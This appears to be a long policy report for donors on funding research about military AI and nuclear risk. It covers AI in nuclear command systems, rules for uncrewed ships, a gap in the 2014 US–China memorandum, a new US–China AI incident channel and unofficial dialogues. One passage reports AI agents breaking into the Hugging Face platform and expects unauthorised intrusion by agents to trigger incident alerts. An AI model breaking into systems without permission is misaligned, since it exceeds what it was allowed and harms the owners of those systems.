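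Briefing officials on existing proposals may be the best value for donors. Suppose that a $400,000 study has a 90% chance of being finished, a 40% chance of then leading to a usable proposal, and a 5% chance that an official adopts that proposal. The overall chance is 1.8%, so each adopted proposal costs about $22 million. If a good proposal already exists, and $50,000 of briefings would raise its chance of adoption from 5% to 8%, each additional adoption costs about $1.7 million. These figures are invented, and briefings are useless without a proposal to present, but donors should look for good proposals that nobody is promoting before paying for another study.

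### Three funded projects

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has an early-stage programme on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It began in November 2024 with support from Longview Philanthropy (*IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy*, 2024). In April 2025, a workshop brought together people from policy, the military and the technology industry. They found no credible framework for certifying AI in any military system, let alone in NC3, and too little deep analysis of how AI in NC3 would affect deterrence. They also wanted wargames designed to test decision-support tools under stress.

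According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), Longview then gave more money for an executive committee and four working groups. The intended users include the Pentagon, the National Security Council and US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Neither the institute nor Longview gives the size of the grants. After 13 months, the main public result seems to have been a better list of questions. That is slow for an organisation that has worked on AI and strategic stability since 2017, but Strategic Command could at least apply a standard for certifying software.

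In February, Perry World House (2026) announced its own two-year project, with $385,000 from Longview and PAX sapiens. It is led by Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in cadets and civilians, and Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist. They are looking for measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and a range of political leaders in Washington might accept. This approach is useful because researchers have to think about adoption before they write a proposal.

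In a framing paper later in the year, Perry World House said it expects AI to be a promising subject because nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback" on the interest in AI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, while worry about AI has kept some international cooperation going. Quarrels over nuclear forces could also spoil talks about AI. The project should finish in early 2028, during the last year of the current US presidential term, so its proposals may have to wait for the next administration.

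Founders Pledge gave $400,000 for one year of work on ending a nuclear war, by Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake at the American Enterprise Institute. The grant pays for advocacy as well as research, and its subjects include communication between the warring sides and negotiation with the help of AI. Pairing an arms-control centre with a conservative think tank may help the results stay influential after a change of government. But one year is short for both research and advocacy, and the advocacy will probably suffer if the research runs late.

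### Is the subject still neglected?

The strategic risks of military AI have attracted much more attention since 2022. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's *AI for peace* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covered a meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates warned about AI and nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) complains that funders have already backed "scores" of studies of AI's readiness to use nuclear weapons. The funders it lists include the US defence and energy departments, Carnegie, the Future of Life Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

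The essay does not list the studies, and scores of them need not cost much. Sixty studies at $100,000 each would come to $6 million, probably spread over several years. Its more important claim is that the money is going to the wrong question. It argues that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war, so researchers should worry about arms races, misperception and weapons that leave people less time to decide. If that is right, a donor should ask which questions within "AI and nuclear weapons" are neglected, rather than whether the topic as a whole is.

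The Consortium's first round of grants suggests that AI still gets less funding than the funders intended. The Consortium launched in April 2025 with $10.2 million over two years and a particular interest in how nuclear weapons interact with space and AI, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Three projects on space received $1.36 million, a quarter of the first round. Only the Perry World House project clearly studies the effects of AI, and they are only part of its work. Carnegie's separate call on new technologies did more for AI, as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) shows, though most of the seven grants cover several technologies at once.

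The table lists prices for projects on five questions that could be very important. Some projects cover only part of their question.

| Question | Closest funded work | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do serving officers trust AI too much? | No separate grant identified | – | – |
| How would rival autonomous systems interact in a crisis? | Center for a New American Security, on rules for incidents | $200,000 | Founders Pledge |
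| How would language models affect command staffs? | Rhode Island School of Design, on technology and nuclear decisions in a crisis | $500,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| How would language models affect command staffs? | Arms Control Association and partners, on AI safety in nuclear operations | $500,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Can nuclear forces still survive a first strike? | Federation of American Scientists and a British partner, on mobile launchers | $500,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
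| How could a nuclear war be stopped? | James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Founders Pledge |
| How could a nuclear war be stopped? | New America and two universities | $650,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |

**Automation bias in serving officers.** The main experiments used civilians and cadets, not experienced officers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project* studies what makes national security elites willing to adopt new technology, but willingness to adopt a system is different from the ability to catch its mistakes. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between cadets and civilians (8% against 18%), researchers would need fewer than 200 people in each group, even if each person received wrong advice only once. One of the Consortium's small grants of up to $200,000 should cover such an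 experiment. Getting an armed force to lend its officers and allow publication would be harder, so a donor should look for a team that already has permission.

**Rival systems in a crisis.** This looks like the most neglected of the five. AI Frontiers warns that because states hide what their AI can do, opposing systems will probably first meet in a real confrontation. Yet none of the 31 nuclear projects that Carnegie and the Consortium announced between October 2025 and January 2026 has this as its stated subject. It is also not among the main topics on the MATS page where Longview grantmaker Matthew Gentzel offers to supervise research fellows, although the page mentions AI-enabled targeting and AI in nuclear command.

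To study how encounters between autonomous patrol boats might lead to fighting, a funder could pay several teams to write patrol software separately, under different rules on when to shoot, and then run thousands of simulated encounters between the programs. The results could show which combinations of rules tend to end in a battle, and whether a simple change, such as a compulsory pause after the first shot, prevents it. They would not predict how real Chinese and American boats behave.

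**Language models in command staffs.** Researchers have done a fair amount of work on what models recommend, but much less on what people do with the recommendations. AI Frontiers plausibly claims that leaders would never follow a machine against their own judgement, but this doesn't cover leaders who have not yet formed one. A wargame with good and bad AI advice could test how they respond. Because companies replace their models within months, findings about how people treat advice should stay useful for longer than findings about one model.

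Funding for research on the survival of nuclear forces has recently increased. Besides the work on mobile launchers, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave Princeton $500,000 to evaluate how new technologies affect nuclear stability. Carnegie says its grantees disagree about how these technologies affect nuclear dangers, and some see too little evidence that nuclear strategy has fundamentally changed. This disagreement is a good reason to study the question, but it doesn't show that the question is neglected. Experts whom NTI interviewed raised the less familiar danger that an enemy could use AI and personal data to target the people who keep nuclear forces secure. Outsiders might investigate this danger with commercially available data, which would not help them study how to find submarines.

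**Ending a nuclear war.** Founders Pledge argues that funders spend far less on limiting a nuclear war than on preventing one. This is probably true, but its own grant is not the only one for limiting a war. In January 2026 the Consortium announced $650,000 for the New America project in the table and $450,000 for Search for Common Ground to build a platform that simulates ways to de-escalate, so another general study would add less than the first one did. AI's part in the problem is less well understood. For example, it is unclear how a leader could prove that a ceasefire message is genuine when convincing fakes are easy to make.

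### Secret systems and artificial wargames

Outside researchers rarely know how a military system works, or even whether it exists. Participants in the NC3 workshop said it would take substantial work just to understand how far AI is entering nuclear systems and how states would certify it. A study based on a wrong guess about these systems could lead to a rule that doesn't apply to any system in use.

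Perry World House replies that commercial companies developed much of the technology, so the standards and testing methods are partly public. This reply is persuasive for language models and image recognition but weak for sonar or early-warning satellites. It works best for questions about people. For example, researchers can study whether tired officers check an alarm without the real software, if they have a realistic imitation and suitable officers to take part.

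Perry World House thinks rapid changes in AI are less of a problem for research than they seem, because armed forces adopt technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years. The history of the US targeting software Maven supports this. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* dates the start of the project to April 2017, nine years before reports of its heavy use against Iran. However, once a force has built a system around AI, it can replace the model much faster.

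Wargames are artificial, and researchers run many of them too few times to prove much. Suppose teams use nuclear weapons in three of ten games with AI advice and in one of ten without it. Even if the advice made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than half the time. A donor should ask how many games a project will run and whether it will assign teams at random.

Realism matters less in a wargame if the aim is to compare proposals. Suppose two similar groups of players handle the same accident, each using a different message format. If one format causes far fewer misunderstandings, it is probably better, even if both groups are calmer than real officers would be. Wargames are also good for finding faults nobody had thought of. But they are a bad way to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and donors should be suspicious of a project that promises such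 an estimate.

### Should defence ministries pay instead?

Governments already fund some of this research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* describes earlier work with Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and proposals for confidence-building measures that the State Department supported. Private funding adds little if it only replaces such support.

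But ministries tend to pay for research on questions they already have, and Vaddi's colleagues were not asking about AI. Private donors can fund the first study before officials see the need, then leave the expensive follow-up to a ministry. They can also fund work that requires independence from government. Chinese experts, for example, may speak more freely to a university than to a Pentagon contractor. Before funding a project, a donor should ask whether the applicants approached a government and what it said. It is encouraging if officials refused because the topic was too sensitive, but the donor has reason to decline if they had already done the work.

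### Research that speeds up adoption

Safety research could also make armed forces adopt AI faster. The Institute for Security and Technology wants "safe and secure integration" of AI into nuclear command, control, and communications, as well as human control over it. Cautious officers currently have a reason to refuse such systems, because there is no credible way to certify them. A good standard would remove that reason. If the standard halved the chance that each system fails, but commanders then installed three times as many, the expected number of failures would rise by half.

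The usual argument for safety research is that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, so it had better be safe. This is convincing for logistics and much conventional targeting, where adoption is well under way. It is less convincing for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to AI Frontiers, there is little military demand for AI in nuclear decisions, and a delay of a few years there might do very little harm. The risk that research speeds up adoption also depends on what the researchers produce. A finding that officers stop checking alarms after a month of good performance mainly helps those who want to slow adoption, whereas a training method that fixes the problem also helps those who want to proceed. A donor who funds work on certification could require it to specify which uses should fail whatever the test results, such as software that passes on an attack warning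 before a person has seen the raw data.

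## Confidence-building measures between military rivals

Most confidence-building measures (CBMs) are modest rules, or promises to share information, on matters where both sides would lose from an accident. For example, two navies that expect to fight each other one day can still agree not to aim their guns at each other's ships. Aiming a gun gains a captain very little, and the other crew may mistake it for the start of an attack and respond, leading to a battle that neither government wanted.

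Confidence-building measures need much less trust than arms control because there is less to gain from cheating. A state that secretly keeps 500 missiles above a treaty limit gains a military advantage, so its rival will insist on inspections. A captain who breaks a rule against mock attacks gains almost nothing, and the other crew sees it at once and can do the same the next day. Both navies will keep the rule as long as they prefer it to a return to mock attacks.

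A shared rule also makes a rival's behaviour easier to interpret. If a navy always announces its exercises, an unannounced one stands out. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a security policy website, confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but a departure from the agreed behaviour could give early warning of it.

Messages after an accident are harder to get right because an attacker can send them too. Suppose a rival's drone fires on a ship, and the ship's government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The rival then reports a malfunction. If states send such a report after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story, the government should raise its estimate of an accident to 75%. If states sent the report equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 50%. A report is therefore more convincing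 if it comes with a step that an attacker would be very reluctant to take, such as pulling every nearby boat back by 20 miles.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-known confidence-building measure between two navies is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. For years their ships had shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed weapons at one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew.

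Under the agreement, ships that follow a rival's fleet must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side uses agreed signals to show what its ships are about to do, and normally gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers from both meet every year to review complaints.

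The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail, and barely covered submerged submarines. It also gave nobody inspection rights.

By most accounts, dangerous encounters became much less common after 1972, although the two fleets met as often as before. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, more than 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without a serious clash. Some later encounters were still dangerous. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet coastal waters, a dispute that rules of good seamanship could not settle.

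The agreement probably deserves part of the credit for the improvement, but nobody can say whether that part is a quarter or three-quarters. Relations were already getting better in 1972, and two governments ready to sign such a text have probably already told their captains to be more careful. They also signed after some unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely whatever they did. The best evidence that the agreement itself helped comes from the early 1980s, when relations were terrible but the annual meetings continued and the navies did not return to the habits of the 1960s.

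Fewer incidents also don't mean a proportionally smaller risk of war. Suppose that rival ships meet 90 times a year in calm periods and ten times in crises, and that the chance of a meeting leading to war is one in a million in calm periods and one in 10,000 in a crisis. Crises then account for more than 90% of the risk. A rule that halved the danger of calm meetings alone would lower the total risk by only 4%, while one that made crisis meetings alone 10% less dangerous would lower it by 9%. The events of October 1973 are therefore better evidence for the agreement than the lower number of incidents in ordinary years, though they are only one case.

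How the two sides reached the agreement may matter as much as its terms. Naval officers did much of the negotiating, with little publicity. They knew what it was like to have another ship cut across their bow, and they did not try to resolve the larger dispute between their governments.

### What hotlines have done

A simpler measure is a hotline, like the teleprinter link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in each capital that exchange notices about weapons and tests, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents.

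The centres have an advantage over a line kept only for emergencies because their staff send and receive routine notices, so they know the equipment, the forms and the people at the other end. An emergency line that has gone unused for five years may fail because of something as simple as an outdated contact list.

A hotline cannot make the other side change its behaviour, so it is better suited to explaining accidents than to protesting deliberate acts. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. The message may have discouraged something worse, but the vote was eight days away and much of the damage was already done.

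### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, the idea from Ruhl's 2022 report, would apply the approach of the Cold War measures to military AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) worked on the idea in a draft paper, which Founders Pledge describes in its notes on the 2023 workshop. The draft covered ships and aircraft in the rivalry between the United States and China in the Indo-Pacific over the next five to 15 years. It presented the possible rules mostly as questions. Each rule would help in a different way if, for example, two uncrewed patrol boats met at night near a disputed reef.

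Notification is probably the easiest measure. One navy tells the other, through its usual military contacts or a dedicated line, that uncrewed boats will patrol a certain area for the next week. The other side's officers then know that a small, fast shape on their radar is probably one of those boats. But they also learn where to look, so navies would probably announce areas rather than routes, and leave out the deployments they care about most.

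Marking a craft with a standard light or radio signal would show observers how autonomous it is. This would help a captain hailing a boat who needs to know whether anyone is there to answer, but it could also help one who wants to ram the boat or jam its communications. A mark for "autonomous" would also often be wrong, since many boats will be able to turn autonomy on and off. A mark that means only "nobody on board" would be more reliable and reveal less.

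States could also agree to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, or to restrict what the craft do there. A rival can check compliance fairly well because it needs to know only where a boat is, not what software it runs. Agreeing on such zones is politically difficult. In the South China Sea, a state that accepts a closed zone around a reef may seem to accept another state's claim to the reef, and zones close to China's coast would disadvantage the United States more than China. Small zones that move with a carrier group would avoid some of these problems.

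The boldest idea is a "shoot second" declaration, a public promise that a state's armed autonomous systems will not fire first but will return fire. A state can make this promise alone, without a treaty. The promise is easier to accept for uncrewed boats than for crewed ships, because holding fire risks a machine rather than a crew.

The promise is weak because it relies on software to judge who fired. If each boat wrongly concluded that it was under fire in one encounter out of 10,000, and there were 5,000 encounters a year between two such boats, false alarms would still start about one exchange of fire a year. The promise would then allow both boats to keep shooting. It would do more good if the boats also had to withdraw after the first shot, or wait for a person's permission to return fire. Navies would resist this where they expect a real attack, because a boat waiting for permission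 is easy to sink.

If a military's AI system fires by accident, a short message to the rival within the first hour, giving the time and place and stating that nobody ordered the shot, could prevent retaliation. Months later, a fuller accident report could help both sides avoid the same fault. The short message is much more realistic, because a full report on why a targeting system failed would also show the rival how to make it fail again.

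In its draft, CNAS asked whether it would be enough for autonomous ships to obey the existing international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Those regulations determine which vessel must give way, which would prevent many accidents, but they don't cover when a vessel may shoot. CNAS also asked whether states should restrict the autonomy of systems that can carry nuclear weapons. Such a rule could matter more than all the others, but Founders Pledge notes that the United States and China have no nuclear arms-control agreement to add it to.

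### A gap in the 2014 memorandum

The United States and China already have voluntary rules for encounters between their forces. They agreed on rules for ships in a 2014 memorandum and added aircraft in 2015. The rules are based partly on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than 20 navies, including theirs, accepted in 2014.

The CNAS draft found that these rules may not apply to uncrewed vessels. The first section of the 2014 memorandum defines "military vessel" by reference to a paragraph of the code and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's marks, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and have a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed boat easily meets the first two conditions. A lawyer could argue that an officer ashore commands it and that the operators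 ashore are its crew, but this argument is strained, and it gets weaker the more autonomous the boat is.

If a Chinese destroyer or an American uncrewed boat passes dangerously close to the other, it may not be breaking the rules. The two countries have already quarrelled over an uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines, in front of the American ship that had launched it, and China returned it five days later. The glider was a small, unarmed research instrument, and a dispute over an armed boat would be more serious.

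The gap looks easy to close. The two navies could add a sentence saying that, for the purposes of these rules only, a military vessel includes any uncrewed craft that armed forces operate. The phrase "for the purposes of these rules only" would matter because warships have special legal rights that a government might refuse to grant to every drone its rival launches.

An obvious place to raise it is the regular talks on safety at sea held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers from both countries review these rules. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that they met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules during the year, and agreed on topics for the working group's 2027 meeting. The article does not list the topics.

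### What the CNAS project produced

The $200,000 from the Founders Pledge fund and its German partner paid for the draft paper and the 2023 workshop in Washington, where Thomas Shugart and Paul Scharre of CNAS led a discussion of the draft. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, then ran a crisis exercise.

The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area and seemed close to war. Schneider divided the participants into groups and asked each to consider how the crisis would develop, depending on which CBMs the two countries had agreed to beforehand.

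The exercise was well designed because it compared measures instead of trying to predict a war. But a single afternoon with a few groups is not enough to separate a measure's effect from that of the participants' personalities. Ruhl writes that the exercise revealed several areas for improvement in the draft, but does not say which measures helped.

A more serious limitation is that the draft was an American text, and the workshop tested it mainly on Americans. Participants who had recently met Chinese experts in unofficial talks offered useful but second-hand views on what the Chinese government might accept. The CNAS working group, which Open Philanthropy funded for about half as much, was supposed to include Chinese and Russian experts from the start.

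Ruhl admitted after the workshop that the ideas would make a difference only if governments implemented them. He describes a draft paper and an audience of influential people, but doesn't mention any government using the draft. The project did find the problem with the definition of a military vessel, which is a respectable result for $200,000 because earlier writing on the subject was mostly abstract. A donor considering funding a follow-up should ask CNAS for the final text and which offices received it.

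### The case against

China has a record of not answering when a crisis begins. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime safety meetings and talks between military commanders in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary.

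Chinese officers may be unable to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Beijing has also long suspected that crisis hotlines and safety rules mostly make American forces more comfortable operating near China's coast. If China is refusing to talk for this second reason, better equipment will not help.

This objection is very strong against hotlines but much weaker against rules of behaviour. A captain can keep his distance, or a boat's software can make it withdraw after the first shot, without anyone answering a call. A hotline that carries written messages can also be of some use even when no one answers, since a government may read a notice of a malfunction long before it decides to reply. Working-level meetings have also resumed. In addition to the talks in Shanghai, a group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026,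 according to Global Times. But these meetings took place while relations were improving, so they are weak evidence of what China would do after the next collision.

Another objection is that nobody can inspect a rival's software from the outside. A state could promise that its boats will shoot second, load different code the next day and break the promise when war starts. A limit on how "intelligent" a boat's software may be would therefore be worthless. Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check, because the other navy can observe over hundreds of encounters whether the boats keep their distance, stay out of a zone and respond to signals. A good record still wouldn't prove how the boats will behave under fire. Navies are similarly unsure how the captain of a crewed ship will behave, but a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, while a new captain affects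 only one ship.

Voluntary rules may also break down when they are most needed. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks concedes that states can easily abandon such measures and adds that the negotiations can become an end in themselves. A donor could pay for ten years of meetings that produce no rule that commanders follow.

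Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant to prevent wars that start through accidents or misreadings, and none would have stopped Russia from invading Ukraine. This makes them less useful to anyone who thinks the next great-power war will be deliberate. They may also fail in a tense crisis in which neither side has decided to fight, because leaders may be tempted to drop the rules to look determined. Most of the risk of accidental war lies in such crises. Rules that navies have practised for years are probably more likely to survive a crisis than promises between presidents, because officers follow them out of habit. The 1973 standoff between the US and Soviet fleets in the Mediterranean gives some support to this view.

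It is unclear whether China fears accidents enough to want confidence-building measures. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, its government recognised that the technology could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Governments write such papers partly for show, so China's behaviour in the talks that began in 2026 will be better evidence.

### The new US–China channel

In September 2026 the two governments themselves agreed on a CBM for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The Biden administration had already held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

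At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement.

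The announcement left the important details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor interviewed by AFP asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what happens after an alert.

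Experts who spoke to VOA mostly had civilian accidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anyone's permission. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

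If the threshold for using the channel is high, the first message might arrive during a real emergency, between people who have never spoken. A low threshold would give the staff regular practice, as at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but each message would also reveal something about how things go wrong at a country's AI companies. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

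The channel was still unfinished in November, when Bessent told an audience that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but an officer who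 approves a hundred targets an hour could still count as "involved".

The exchange between the United States and China was due by November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the meeting as part of their trade talks, but no confirmation has emerged that it took place.

Bessent and He are in charge of economic policy, so disputes over tariffs and chips could damage the relationship on which their AI talks depend. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the détente. But both men have direct access to their presidents, which few military officers have, and Trump and Xi are expected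 to meet again in Miami in December.

A more basic problem is that no one is clearly responsible for handling an accident with an armed autonomous boat. Economic officials run the AI channel, and they are thinking about hackers and rogue agents. Naval officers run the maritime talks, and their rules may not count the boat as a military vessel. If one of these boats sank a ship, each group could reasonably assume that the other would deal with it.

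Russia is not part of the AI channel. However, Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that Putin, Xi and Trump issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen promising to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Those discussions, if they happen, would be the first official setting in which all three leaders could consider AI in nuclear early warning, though the declaration, as Sputnik describes it, does not mention AI.

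### What private money can still add

Official talks have left donors little reason to fund another report arguing that Washington and Beijing should set up an AI hotline. Detailed proposals have become more valuable, because officials have promised a channel but have not yet defined an incident, a threshold or a message format. A good two-page draft from outsiders in the first weeks of a negotiation may have more influence than a 100-page study a year later.

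Adding the sentence on uncrewed vessels to the 2014 memorandum is the best candidate. CNAS has already done much of the legal work, the two navies will meet again in 2027, and the change requires neither side to give up a weapon. As an invented example, if $100,000 of drafting and briefings raised the chance of this change by two percentage points, each additional success would cost $5 million. That is a tenth of the $50 million per agreement in the earlier calculation for a $250,000 grant, although a single clause would prevent fewer wars than a full agreement. The increase could easily be zero if Beijing sees an advantage in keeping American drones outside the rules.

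Donors could also pay for exercises to test the incident channel. Former officials from both countries could act out an accident with an autonomous boat, trying different message formats and different rules about who gets the first call. This would test whether the economic officials and the naval officers would know how to use the channel, which a ministry would find somewhat embarrassing to discover in front of its rival. Perry World House's two-year project on AI and nuclear weapons might be able to include such an exercise.

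Communications equipment is a less promising use of the money. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflicts. A system that keeps working under attack would be valuable in a war between nuclear powers. In the American disputes with China, though, the existing lines seem to have worked, but nobody answered the calls.

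Private groups can keep working when official relations break down, which governments do badly. If China cancels the maritime talks again, as it did in 2022, the officers involved will move to other posts and the drafts will be set aside. At the rates in the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' sample budget, keeping two researchers on the subject for a year, so that a finished text is ready when the talks resume, would cost about $138,000.

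## Unofficial dialogues between rival powers

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between people such as retired generals, former diplomats and university scientists, who can often still meet when their governments have stopped talking. (Official diplomacy is "Track 1", and "Track 1.5" talks include some serving officials.) The participants cannot sign agreements for their governments, so a dialogue lowers the risk of war only if something they learned or drafted reaches people in office.

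### How a round works

The host, usually a think tank or a university, chooses a subject and invites people of similar rank from each country. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, which draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, advises funders to look for hosts who can attract former officials and even friends of current leaders. In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the party line, but they speak more frankly over dinner or at the bar, which is one reason nearly every organiser and participant interviewed wanted to meet in person. Participants mostly exchange information in early rounds and may work on a specific problem, such as the wording of a rule, in later ones.

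Ideas from these dialogues reach officials in several ways. Participants brief their governments, sometimes over a beer with former colleagues. A government may ask them to suggest an idea unofficially, so that a refusal embarrasses nobody. Some participants later take government jobs. Others report to intelligence services, and one interviewee said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese agencies. Hosts tend to accept this because a spy's report may be the quickest way to get a reassuring message to Beijing.

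The best-known example from the Cold War is Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both sides. When talks on a nuclear test ban stalled because the Soviet Union rejected American inspectors, Pugwash participants proposed sealed "black box" detectors that could tell a test from an earthquake. Two senior US officials credited them with a breakthrough. The 1963 treaty did not use the boxes, since it left underground tests legal, so the proposal helped mainly by getting the talks moving again.

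Founders Pledge also describes a more recent case, from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker, then at the Pentagon, says that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues and that it reached American leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was coming. This would be an impressive result, but the account rests on one anonymous source. General Mark Milley, who made one of the calls, told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence had prompted it. Both accounts could be true if the dialogues were one of several ways the United States learned of the fear.

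### What the donor pays for

A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to Founders Pledge. The main expenses are hotel and conference rooms for about a week, and briefings before and after. Some hosts also pay participants a fee and fly them business class. If each ticket cost $6,000, flights for 20 people would cost $120,000.

Founders Pledge defends the comforts of these meetings, arguing that senior people may not come without them and that the useful conversations happen during coffee breaks and dinners. This is plausible, although the participants who recommend good hotels benefit personally from staying in them. A donor could ask the host which guests would not have come to a cheaper venue.

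Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropy gives $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. At the prices above, that would pay for three to 40 sessions, a range too wide to show whether the field is short of money.

According to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues faced collapse for lack of funds until a $200,000 grant to its host, Pacific Forum, revived it. This account comes from a fundraising page, but if it is right, the grant paid for talks that would otherwise not have happened. Chinese delegates reportedly said at the talks that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, though Founders Pledge warns against taking such assurances at face value.

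### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It grew out of a forum that Tsinghua held in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. By January 2025 the two teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, led the American team. The Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, funded the dialogue.

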